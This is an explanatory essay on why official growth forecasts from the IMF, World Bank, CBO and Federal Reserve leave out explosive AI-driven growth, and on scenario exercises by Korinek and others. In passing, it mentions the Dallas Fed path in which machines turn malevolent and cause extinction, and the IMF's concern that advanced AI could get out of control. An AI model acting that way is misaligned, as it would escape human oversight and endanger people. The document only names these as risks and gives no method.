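The IMF (2026) built its April forecast for the world by adding up forecasts for individual countries. To keep these consistent, staff took energy prices from futures markets as of 10 March and assumed that current fiscal and trade policies would continue. They treated some temporary US tariffs as permanent, although the tariffs would lapse after 150 days unless Congress extended them. For October, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) held most exchange rates at their August averages and assumed an oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026.

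These assumptions are neutral starting points that let readers see what the forecast depends on, not predictions that nothing will change. Forecasters can take a neutral figure for oil from futures prices, but no market provides one for the productivity gains from AI, and the obvious substitute is the past trend.

The IMF can replace its single baseline forecast. In April, the war in the Middle East made it so hard to settle on consistent assumptions that staff instead published a "reference forecast" and two worse scenarios, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They returned to a traditional baseline in July, The News reported in *IMF edges 2026 global growth forecast lower to 3pc*. Uncertainty about AI has not led to a similar change.

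### Why trend estimates lag

Potential growth is roughly the growth of hours worked plus the growth of output per hour. If hours grow by 0.3 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, potential growth is 1.8 percent. Forecasters can project hours fairly easily from population data. Productivity is harder to project because it varies a lot from year to year, so they smooth it.

The simplest way is a moving average over, say, the past ten years. Another common method is the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which draws a smooth trend τ through the data y (here the logarithm of productivity) by minimising:

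Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ × Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum keeps the trend close to the data. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the trend's growth rate from changing quickly. Economists often use a λ of 100 for annual data.

Suppose productivity has grown at 1.5 percent a year for decades, then jumps to 3 percent and stays there. The two methods give these estimates of the trend:

| Years of faster growth | Actual growth | Ten-year average | Hodrick-Prescott filter |
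|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.65% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.95% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

After three years, both estimates have risen by only about a third of the true increase. A forecaster who projected the ten-year average forward from that point would underestimate productivity a decade later by about 10 percent.

Forecasters accept this delay because a faster method produces more false alarms. If annual growth typically strays from its trend by 1 percentage point, a ten-year average will typically be off by 0.3 points and a two-year average by 0.7. Anyone relying on two years of data would regularly mistake a good year for a change in the trend. Growth estimates also get revised. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) notes that an estimate of US growth in the first half of the year had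 gone up from 1.8 to 2.4 percent. That 0.6-point revision is larger than most institutions' estimates of what AI adds in a year.

The delay would be much worse in an acceleration. If growth had been 2 percent for years and then went to 4, 8, 16 and 30 percent in successive years, the ten-year average would be 7 percent in the year growth reached 30. No competent forecaster would publish that 7 percent, because by then the acceleration would be obvious without a filter. Forecasters who use trend estimates would therefore not miss explosive growth for long once it began, but the estimates would not help them predict it beforehand, when a forecast would be most useful.

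### AI in the IMF's 2026 forecasts

The IMF's baseline already includes AI as a source of demand. Companies are buying chips and building data centres, and this spending counts as output immediately, whether or not AI later raises productivity. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the slight improvement in the October forecast largely to AI infrastructure. Countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand, benefited most. The IMF had already raised its 2026 forecast for South Korea by 0.7 percentage points in July.

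But investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment goes from 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP, it directly adds about half a percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 1.5 percent, it adds almost nothing the year after. Imports also reduce the contribution to growth. At the end of 2025, US spending on technology was strong but added little to US GDP because so much of the equipment came from abroad.

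The IMF's forecast therefore depends directly on what it assumes about the investment boom. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) for the July update gives two assumptions about AI: the technology cycle moderates from its current pace, and there is no exogenous boost to productivity, meaning one that staff add from outside the forecast. Any gains already in the data still affect the trend, but staff added none for the future. They listed faster AI adoption separately, as a risk that could push growth above the forecast.

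In January, IMF economists estimated that AI could raise world growth by up to 0.3 percentage points in 2026 and by 0.1 to 0.8 points a year over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Adding even the highest estimate to July's forecast of 3.4 percent for 2027 gives only 4.2 percent, which is still in the historical band. Leaving out this boost makes the IMF's baseline lower than it might be, but it doesn't explain why the baseline excludes explosive growth.

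The October forecasts also assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to the Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Their treatment of productivity is less clear. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an article in a Chinese financial newspaper, summarises the IMF's view that nobody yet knows when AI will affect supply or by how much. It also describes a more optimistic IMF scenario in which larger and earlier productivity gains put world GDP 0.6 percent above the baseline by 2029. This suggests that the October baseline may include some smaller, later gains. If so, they are too small to stand out in growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027.

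Oil probably explains more of the pickup between those two years than AI does. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that in the baseline, the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route, reopens in March 2027 and conditions are mostly back to normal by October. In July, the IMF described a similar pattern as a V-shaped recovery from the effects of the war.

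A forecast for 2027 can reasonably leave out most of AI's effect on productivity, because companies take time to reorganise and an error of a few tenths of a percentage point is small compared with the effects of a war. Leaving it out is much harder to defend in projections that run to 2031, because AI and its adoption both have five years to advance. The IMF's April report called medium-term prospects "lackluster" and mentioned higher growth from AI only as a possibility.

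### The long-run figures in the United States

CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for AI, which makes output about 1 percent higher after ten years. The effect is not visible in CBO's headline figures, which CRFB (2026), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, gives as 2.2 percent growth in 2026 and 1.8 percent a year after that. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, but it also expects an ageing population to keep labour supply growth slow. Lower immigration reduces growth further.

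AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* compares this with the US administration's projection of 3.0 percent growth a year. At that rate, the economy would be about 12 percent larger after ten years than CBO projects. This gap is about twelve times as large as CBO's entire allowance for AI, but both projections are well within the historical range.

CBO has a practical reason to be careful. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, finds that GDP growth affects projected deficits far more than any other variable. CBO already projects federal debt of 175 percent of GDP by 2056. If it assumed more growth from AI, the projected debt would shrink before any of that growth had occurred.

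The Federal Reserve's nearest equivalent is a longer-run growth estimate. Every quarter, each member of its interest rate committee submits the growth rate they expect the economy to converge to. Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* shows that the median rose from 1.8 to 2.0 percent in March 2026, and Yardeni Research has it unchanged in June. 证券时报's *美联储FOMC经济预期*, a Chinese report on the September projections, gives shorter-term medians of 2.3 percent for 2026, 2.4 percent for 2027 and 2.2 percent for 2028.

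The committee does not publish a separate adjustment for AI, so the projections do not show whether AI was a reason for the increase in March. If AI accounted for the entire increase, the members' allowance for it would be 0.2 percentage points a year, twice CBO's.

These longer-run estimates change slowly. In the St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2026), the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates was 2.7 percent in February 2009, had fallen to 2.0 percent by June 2025, and was 2.1 percent a year later. In October 2026, Warsh said that productivity growth was strong and that the economy appeared to have grown faster in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Even if growth rose to 3 percent and stayed there, a ten-year average that started at 2 percent would rise by only a tenth of a point a year.

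### The most likely path and the average path

The committee's members submit the outcomes they consider most likely, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). Statisticians call the most likely outcome the mode, and the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, the mean. A forecast of the mode that leaves out an unlikely but extreme outcome can be far from the mean.

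Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the world economy will grow at 3 percent a year for the next decade and a 5 percent chance that it will grow at 30 percent. The mode is 3 percent. The mean is:

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.35 percent

Compounding makes the difference in output much larger. Ten years of 3 percent growth multiplies output by 1.34, and ten years of 30 percent growth multiplies it by 13.8. Mean output after ten years is therefore:

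0.95 × 1.34 + 0.05 × 13.8 = 1.97

This is 46 percent more than in the most likely case, and it is what steady growth of 7 percent a year would produce. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of 30 percent growth | Most likely growth | Mean growth | Mean output after ten years, compared with the most likely path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3.3% | 9% higher |
| 5% | 3% | 4.35% | 46% higher |
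| 10% | 3% | 5.7% | 1.9 times as high |
| 40% | 3% | 13.8% | 4.7 times as high |

The second column never changes. A forecaster could believe that explosive growth was almost as likely as not and still publish 3 percent without breaking any rule of the method. The median, or middle outcome, would also stay at 3 percent until the chance of explosive growth reached a half.

The Federal Reserve takes the median of the outcomes its members consider most likely, which hides even more. Eighteen members submitted projections in June 2026. If eight of them had put longer-run growth at 30 percent and the other ten at 2 percent, the median would still have been 2 percent. The published range rules out anything like this, because its midpoint was 2.1 percent and a top estimate of 30 percent would therefore require a bottom estimate of about minus 26 percent. So it appears that none of the eighteen considered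 explosive growth the most likely outcome, though the figures don't show whether any of them gave it a 5 or 20 percent chance.

The IMF's staff also describe the balance of risks around their baseline, and in July they considered it tilted to the downside. If they meant that the average outcome was worse than the baseline, they can't have given explosive growth in 2027 much of a chance. Even a 1 percent chance would have raised mean growth by almost 0.3 percentage points, and the risks from war and falling share prices would have had to outweigh that. But few people expect explosive growth as early as 2027, so this is weak evidence of what the IMF's economists believe about the 2030s.

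Publishing the mode makes sense for many users of these forecasts. A central bank setting interest rates for the next few months needs to know what the economy will probably do, and the forecaster in the example above does not expect growth of 4.35 percent in either case. But a finance ministry planning its debt or pensions for thirty years needs to know how much the unlikely outcomes would change its plans, and it cannot learn that from a baseline of 3 percent.

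## How upside and tail scenarios are built

A scenario doesn't have to be likely, so an institution could publish one with 30 percent growth beside a baseline of 3 percent, and few readers would mistake it for a prediction. The World Bank and the IMF both published AI scenarios in 2026, but even in the fastest, the world economy grows only about 4 percent a year.

### The World Bank's ceiling

In the World Bank's June 2026 analysis, Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm build their three AI scenarios on a baseline of slowing TFP growth. World TFP growth fell from 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s to 1.1 percent in the 2010s, and is about 0.8 percent through the 2030s in their baseline. Each scenario adds a boost from AI in every year from 2026 to 2039. The potential growth figures below assume that potential growth without AI would stay at the 2.2 percent the World Bank projects for this decade.

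| Scenario | Origin of the figure | World TFP growth | World potential growth | Output in 2039 compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Slowdown since the 2000s | 0.8% | 2.2% | |
| +0.6 pp | Midpoint of published estimates | 1.4% | 2.8% | 9% higher |
| +1 pp | More optimistic published estimates | 1.8% | 3.2% | 15% higher |
| "Transformative" | Strongest ten-year record | 2.7% | 4.1% | 30% higher |

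The two smaller boosts are about the size of those from earlier technologies. Kose and Stamm cite estimates that information technology added about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth and that electrification added around 0.9 points in Europe. A boost of 0.6 points would only return TFP growth to its rate in the 2000s.

The transformative scenario assumes that AI brings a repeat of the strongest ten-year productivity growth on record. The wording doesn't specify whether every country matches the best decade of any economy or repeats its own best decade. Either way, the ceiling is a rate that economies have reached before. The calculation includes no measure of what AI can do, so the figure would be the same whether AI could do a tenth of all work or all of it.

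Kose and Stamm call the scenarios "illustrative upper-bound exercises" because they give rich and poor countries the same boost, although poorer countries are less prepared to use AI. In low-income countries, for example, only one person in four used the internet in 2022. The upper bound is therefore on how widely an assumed productivity gain might spread, and has little to do with how capable AI might become.

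The method also leaves out investment. Kose and Stamm add the extra TFP growth directly to output growth and note that other responses could make the effect larger or smaller. If capital earns a third of income, an extra 1.9 points of TFP growth would eventually raise output growth by about 2.9 points (1.9 ÷ ⅔), bringing world growth to about 5 percent, the top of the historical band.

A ceiling based on past records is usually safe for a forecast of this length. If the tenfold rise in the world growth rate that Davidson describes between 1400 and 1900 had been steady, the rate would have risen by only about 7 percent every fourteen years, for instance from 1 percent to 1.07 percent. But people did the thinking in those economies, so this evidence can't settle what would happen if machines did it instead.

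### The IMF's two sets of scenarios

The IMF's January 2026 range for AI's boost to growth is 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. According to the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, where the boost falls in that range depends on how fast AI is adopted and how ready each economy is to use it. Both factors concern how a technology spreads, much like those in the task-based estimates.

The IMF also considered what would happen if the productivity gains fell short of expectations. Central Banking's *Tech-driven global growth vulnerable to shocks, IMF warns* describes the danger as a sharp market correction. The IMF estimated that a moderate correction would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

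In October, IMF economists simulated three paths for AI. The figures appear in an interview with Deniz Igan, who leads the IMF's research on the world economy, by 葛 (2026), in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*:

- In the productivity boom, faster adoption raises world TFP by 0.8 percent over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five. World GDP is 0.6 percent above the baseline by 2029 and nearly 1 percent above it in the long run.
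- In the supply-constrained boom, Asian hardware makers can't keep up with demand. High-tech equipment becomes more expensive and the productivity gains come later, so world GDP is only 0.2 percent higher by 2029. US inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by an extra 0.7 points.
- In the bust, disappointing productivity leads investors to reassess technology companies. US share prices fall by 20 percent and credit becomes harder to get. World GDP is 1.1 percent below the baseline by 2028, with losses of 1.8 percent in the United States and 1.7 percent in Asia.

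The Chinese outlet 凤凰AI研究院, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says the bust would cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. That is a change in one year's growth rate, while the 1.1 percent is a gap in the level of GDP. Both figures can be right if the boom first lifts output slightly above the baseline.

The upside figures are even easier to misread because both are 0.8. January's is in percentage points of growth a year, while October's is a total TFP gain over ten years, or about 0.08 points a year, which makes the October boom tiny.

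Two days after the IMF released the October forecasts, its managing director wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That would raise GDP by roughly 5 percent in total, compared with less than 1 percent in the boom scenario. The two estimates are consistent only if the baseline already includes most of the gain, and there is little sign of that in its growth rates.

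### Why the bad scenarios are more detailed

The IMF's bust scenario lowers output by almost twice as much as its boom scenario raises it, and the losses arrive a year earlier than the gains. This is because its economists chose to simulate a large fall in share prices (20 percent) and a small rise in productivity (0.8 percent).

Economic models don't require such a lopsided choice. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much the AI boom has added to US GDP so far. He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, and that higher share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Because the model is roughly symmetric, a complete reversal would lower GDP by about as much, but faster. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, so his estimates cover only a boom and bust in spending.

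Part of the IMF's job is to watch for financial crises, so its staff have good reason to study losses. AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another and borrow heavily. Georgieva reports that the largest data centre owners' share of investment-grade bond issuance rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. If these companies earn less revenue than expected, lenders and shareholders around the world could lose money. Supervisors need to know whether banks would survive such losses, and a scenario in which everyone prospers doesn't test that.

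Investors could also lose money if AI succeeds. In April 2026, the IMF listed lower expected AI profits as a risk "even if productivity gains are realized", since competition could lead firms to pass the gains on to customers. In October, according to 凤凰AI研究院, it added that advanced AI systems could reduce confidence in AI if they get out of control or if attackers use them for destructive cyberattacks. The IMF's discussion of extreme outcomes therefore includes very capable AI, but as a reason for share prices to fall. The workshop that Barhoumi and colleagues describe considered a wider range of futures, separately from these forecasts.

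### What a fan chart can show

The October IMF report presents its scenarios alongside a chart of the uncertainty around its growth forecast. Forecasters often show such uncertainty in a fan chart, where a line marks the central forecast and the shaded bands around it widen further into the future.

Forecasters usually base the width of the bands on past forecast errors. Suppose forecasts of next year's world growth typically miss by 1 percentage point. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90 percent of outcomes will fall within 1.64 points of the forecast, so a forecast of 3.4 percent would have a band from about 1.8 to 5.0 percent. Some instead run shocks of historical size through a model, which also ties the width to the past.

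The same bell curve puts the chance of growth above 10 percent at about one in 50 billion, and the chance of growth above 30 percent at less than one in 10^155. No forecaster could know these odds, because past errors show how often forecasts miss by a point or two, and the odds of much larger misses come from the formula for the curve.

Thirty years of forecasts are too few to estimate the chance of an extreme event. If explosive growth had a 9.5 percent chance of starting in any given year, thirty years would still pass without it about one time in twenty. Centuries of economic history suggest a much lower chance, but only for economies without advanced AI.

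Forecasters can add judgement by making one side of the fan wider than the other. The Bank of England, which made fan charts popular in the 1990s, joined two halves of bell curves with different widths. With a typical error of l below the most likely outcome and u above it, this gives:

chance of growth above x = [2u / (l + u)] × Q((x − most likely growth) / u)

Here Q(z) is the chance that an ordinary bell curve gives a result more than z typical errors above its centre. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3.4 percent, keeps l at 1 point, and wants to allow a 1 percent chance of growth above 30 percent. Then u must be about 10.5 points. But the chart would also show an 80 percent chance of growth above 5 percent, which the forecaster doesn't believe.

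A forecaster who expects ordinary growth but allows a small chance of something completely different needs two scenarios, each with a probability, rather than a single fan chart. The World Bank gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and the IMF does not say which of its October scenarios is more likely.

### A model that starts from what AI can do

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes AI's abilities as inputs and calculates growth from them. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. One co-author, Charles Jones, is the Stanford economist behind the weak-links argument, and the model assumes fairly severe bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

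A user of the model chooses what share of work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much it helps. Other inputs determine how much of the work AI does alone and how easily displaced workers find jobs. The paper compares three sets of inputs for the United States in 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
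| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output per unit of input on that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 percent. The same equations therefore add 0.4 percentage points to growth in one case and 13.4 in another.

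Most of the difference in TFP comes from simple multiplication, much as in Acemoglu's estimate:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × how often people use it × gain on that work

The model measures the gain as a logarithm, which is 0.30 in the modest case and 0.80 in the extreme one. Labour's share starts at 60 percent, so the result in the modest case is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.7 percent. This matches Acemoglu's total for a decade, but it occurs by 2030. In the extreme case, the three AI inputs (the last three factors) are 2.5, 3 and 2.7 times as large, so the result is 20 times as large.

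People would have to start using AI for far more of their work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 it was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work (the 14 percent of work it could affect, times a 10 percent usage rate). They consider the 14 percent conservative because it relies on data from late 2025 and gives half weight to AI that only assists a worker. Going from 1.4 percent to 30 percent by the start of 2030 would still require a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

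The extreme scenario's weakest assumption is how fast capital grows. By 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent above its path without AI. The model starts with capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP (0.56 × 3.5). Adding that much in three and a half years would take more than half of normal GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited by 凤凰AI研究院, estimates US spending on data centres and related infrastructure at about 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032. The scenario needs about fifteen times that share, and cheaper chips would close only part of the gap.

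Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption goes beyond what five years of saving at historical rates would allow, but argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two. If capital and employment instead stayed on their normal paths, the 7.3 percent TFP growth in the extreme scenario would give GDP growth of about 8 percent, still well above the historical band.

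Other omissions make the model too cautious. It covers only cognitive work and leaves out robots, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030. AI also adds little through research, raising the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent in the extreme scenario, partly because physical tasks hold research back. Faster research doesn't lead to better AI within the model, so anyone who expects AI to improve itself has to enter the result by hand as a larger gain on each task. The paper describes its research effects as probably a lower bound and says the model can't produce the explosive growth found in models with stronger feedback.

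Anthropic, which published the paper, sells AI and so has an interest in large forecasts, which help to justify investment in AI. The extreme scenario's growth rate is close to the top of Dario Amodei's range, and the estimate of how much work AI can affect comes from data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's own model. But the paper states that its views are the authors' own, and readers can test the inputs in a public version of the paper's economic model. A scenario in which 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed also does little to promote AI.

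Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI. The median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario, but about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. A respondent at the 75th percentile on all three main inputs would expect AI to have about one and a half times its effect in the extreme scenario.

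The paper does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. If the probabilities were 60 percent for modest, 30 percent for substantial and 10 percent for extreme, average growth in 2030 would be 4.6 percent, and the extreme scenario would contribute a third of that.

A financial supervisor would also have reason to study the extreme scenario, because banks could take heavy losses in it even while GDP grew faster than ever before. US unemployment would be higher than at its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and many of the unemployed would be office workers and professionals with mortgages. The return on capital would rise by 1.8 percentage points. If the yield on a ten-year bond paying 4 percent rose by as much, the bond would lose about 13 percent of its value.

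## Official documents that do describe explosive growth

In the World Bank's "transformative" scenario, growth reaches only about 4 percent. People at the IMF and several central banks have described AI that would make output grow far faster, but they have done so in a blog post, a workshop note, speeches and conference talks, never in a forecast.

### The Dallas Fed's chart

The best-known example comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks in the US central banking system. In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, charted US GDP per person since 1870 and continued it to 2050 along four paths:

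- The trend path continues the average growth of the past 150 years, about 1.9 percent a year.
- The modest AI path adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.
- In the benign singularity, machines get smarter at an increasing rate until they can produce everything. Scarcity ends, and the line shoots upwards.
- In the other singularity, machines overtake human intelligence, turn malevolent and cause human extinction. The line falls to zero.

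Wynne and Derr call both extreme lines hypothetical and give no equation or growth rate for either. A reader can't tell whether the upward line means unlimited output or growth of 30 percent a year, which would make income per person about 400 times as high by 2050 if it began in 2027. On the extinction line, GDP per person would be undefined once the population reached zero, and it could rise sharply beforehand if machines kept producing while the population fell.

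Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving either extreme much weight. They gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether they meant one chance in a thousand or one in twenty. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as extinction. A probability that low still matters for an average, as in the earlier example of explosive growth.

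Wynne and Derr took the modest path's 0.3 points from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Moneywise calculates that this boost would give each American about $2,900 more a year by 2050, or 3 percent of income. By the same calculation, the median would give about $15,000 and the top of the range about $33,000. The chart therefore shows nothing between a 3 percent gain and infinite wealth, although most of the disagreement among economists is about outcomes in between. Wynne and Derr also discuss whether AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and so raise growth permanently, but none of their four paths shows a lasting rise in growth of ordinary size.

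The political scientist Sean Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that the extreme lines rest on no model, "or even a spreadsheet". He worries that a central bank lends its credibility to science fiction by drawing them. He is right about the missing model, but economists had already published models of explosive growth, so Wynne and Derr could have drawn a line from one of them and stated its assumptions. Richey also argues that growth has stayed on its 1.9 percent trend through every earlier technology. That supports using the trend path as a baseline, but it doesn't show that a central bank should ignore the alternatives.

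Jim Reid, who leads macroeconomic research at Deutsche Bank, thought the chart also needed a disappointing path, in which the AI bubble bursts or deflates and productivity barely improves. He has still used the chart in a client note and in a discussion of government debt that Rogelberg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI's productivity gains are years away*. Reid expects companies to need years to get the full benefit of AI. Rogelberg's article calls the chart's outcomes "data" from the Dallas Fed, although they are two hand-drawn lines.

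### The IMF's workshop

In December 2025 the IMF held a two-day workshop where it asked some of its staff to assume that very capable AI was coming and to work out the consequences. It ran the workshop with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, Anton Korinek's group at the University of Virginia. Barhoumi and colleagues described the workshop in an IMF Note in April 2026.

The speakers on the first day disagreed widely. Ben Jones presented his work on bottlenecks, Basil Halperin a paper on growth explosions, and Giovanni Melina of the IMF the estimate that AI would raise world GDP by nearly 4 percent at most.

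On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts (the Note's main text gives a total of around 50) split into six groups behind closed doors. The participants came from the Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind, RAND, MIT and other institutions, but the Note doesn't name them. Each group discussed one of two scenarios, first with existing policies and then with governments free to respond.

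Both scenarios assume the same AI, which reaches the level of human experts within five years. By the early 2030s it can do most cognitive tasks and, through robots, most physical ones. The organisers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies and noted that it was much faster than median economic forecasts. They set aside whether such AI was likely because they wanted to prepare for events outside past experience.

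The scenarios differ in how quickly people use it:

- In *baseline diffusion*, licensing rules, job protection and safety standards for robots slow adoption. In 2027 investors become disappointed with the returns, and companies that financed data centres with debt get into trouble.
- In *runaway diffusion*, governments do little to slow AI down, and AI agents themselves help to spread it. Robots build more robots, and some companies operate with no employees at all.

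This "baseline" scenario is unrelated to the baseline in the IMF's forecasts and assumes far more capable AI than those forecasts do.

The groups expected output to rise in both scenarios, and faster in the runaway one, but the Note gives no growth rate for either. It has much more detail about what could go wrong. Workers who lose their jobs default on loans, and governments that rely on taxing wages lose revenue just as more people need support. Inflation could rise or fall, since automation increases supply while unemployment reduces spending.

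A rough growth rate would not have been hard to calculate. Suppose runaway diffusion means that AI makes half of all work, measured by cost, free within five years, and that the world economy would otherwise grow at 3 percent a year. The bottleneck formula then gives annual growth of 9 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and 18 percent if it is 0.5. If AI makes 90 percent of work free, it gives 25 and 63 percent. All four rates are well above the historical band, though the time needed to build robots would lower them and displaced workers finding other jobs would raise them.

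The exercise also covers only five years. AI reaches its full abilities at about the end of that period, so the groups discussed the transition but not the growth that might follow.

In their summary of the first day, Barhoumi and colleagues write that automating AI research could create strong feedback as AI improves itself, and that growth could be "bounded or explosive" depending on how strong the feedback is. They consider an explosion avoidable because ideas may get harder to find and because somebody has to check the results. Elsewhere they use Kording and Marinescu's model to argue that explosive growth is unlikely without a major structural change, since AI runs short of physical inputs. But robots that do most physical work and build more robots would be such a change, so this argument is much weaker in the runaway scenario.

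The summary also raises a problem with the hope, which Reid mentions, that countries could grow out of their debts. If investors came to expect very fast growth, interest rates could rise before growth did, and governments would have to pay more on their debts.

The Note carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The authors conclude that policymakers cannot rely on any single baseline for AI, and they recommend updating the scenarios regularly. They do not propose changing the IMF's growth forecasts.

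### Korinek's odds

Two years earlier, Korinek (2023) had made a similar case, with probabilities, in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the IMF's magazine. He asked policymakers to prepare for three scenarios. In the first, AI raises productivity and displaced workers move to better jobs, as in the past. In the other two, AI learns to do all human work, within twenty years in one and within five years in the other. He labelled the twenty-year scenario the baseline.

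His argument depends on whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can handle. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have responded to automation by moving to more complex work. They can keep doing so if human ability has no upper limit, but if it has one, AI will eventually reach it and people will have nothing more complex to move to.

Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent, so the two in which AI learns to do everything had a combined probability between 20 and 90 percent. That range is wide, but it is more informative than anything in the other documents. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from a training institute for public officials in Vienna, also gives each of the three scenarios a probability above 10 percent, and the fastest now takes three to five years.

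The magazine article includes a chart of output and wages from Korinek's model with Donghyun Suh. The same model is the source of the 18 percent growth in Cunningham's table. Output grows much faster in the two scenarios with full automation, because a shortage of workers no longer holds it back. Wages rise at first, then collapse as AI gets close to being able to do everything. Korinek presents the chart as an illustration and warns that regulation or a shortage of chips could slow things down. People might also insist on human judges and priests even if machines could do those jobs.

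Korinek's minimum odds would not change a baseline that shows only the most likely path. The article also did not commit the IMF to anything. The Japanese version of Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023) carries a notice that the magazine's articles do not necessarily reflect IMF policy.

### Barr's scenarios

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) described two hypothetical futures in his February speech *Artificial Intelligence*. In the incremental one, AI mainly helps people do their existing work, and the economy grows somewhat faster. In the transformative one, AI directs scientific research and makes rapid breakthroughs in biotechnology, robotics and energy. AI also helps develop better computers and power sources, which make it more capable.

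Those are the main ingredients of explosive growth in the models above: automated research, robotic factories and AI that contributes to its own improvement. Barr didn't give a growth rate or a probability for them. He called the transformative scenario more speculative and expected elements of both scenarios to occur.

A year later, Barr (2026) described three scenarios in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* The most extreme is a "jobless boom", in which AI's abilities grow exponentially and companies adopt it extremely quickly. This leads to "unprecedented economic growth" and mass unemployment, with much of the population practically unemployable. The other two scenarios are gradual adoption and stalled AI progress.

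Barr thought the research so far fitted gradual adoption best, though it didn't rule out something more extreme. He also pointed out that AI could contribute a lot to growth without making it faster than in the past. If the effects of earlier inventions are fading, the economy may need AI just to keep growing at its old rate.

### Central bank conferences

In June 2026 the Bank of England held a two-day conference called "Transformative artificial intelligence". The programme, *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists speakers from ten other central banks and the BIS. Most sessions covered more ordinary subjects, such as surveys of AI use, the effects on young workers and better short-term forecasts. The exception was a keynote by Korinek.

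Korinek's slides, *Transformative AI* (2026), list the signs of a take-off roughly in the order he expects them. First, money, chips and talent flow into AI, and its abilities advance quickly. Then other sciences speed up and the value of mental work falls. Robots that can build copies of themselves come next, and rapid economic growth comes last. If he is right about the order, GDP would be one of the last measures to show an acceleration.

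Korinek also gave the central bankers a formula for r*, the interest rate, after inflation, at which the economy is in balance. In an economy where machines do all the work:

r* = A − δ

Here A is again yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the depreciation rate. With the earlier figures for today's economy, 0.33 and 0.05, r* would be 28 percent. Current estimates of r* for the United States are mostly one or two percent. The rate would be so much higher because machine owners would receive all the output instead of sharing it with workers. Korinek didn't put numbers into the formula. The result also depends on machines replacing people completely.

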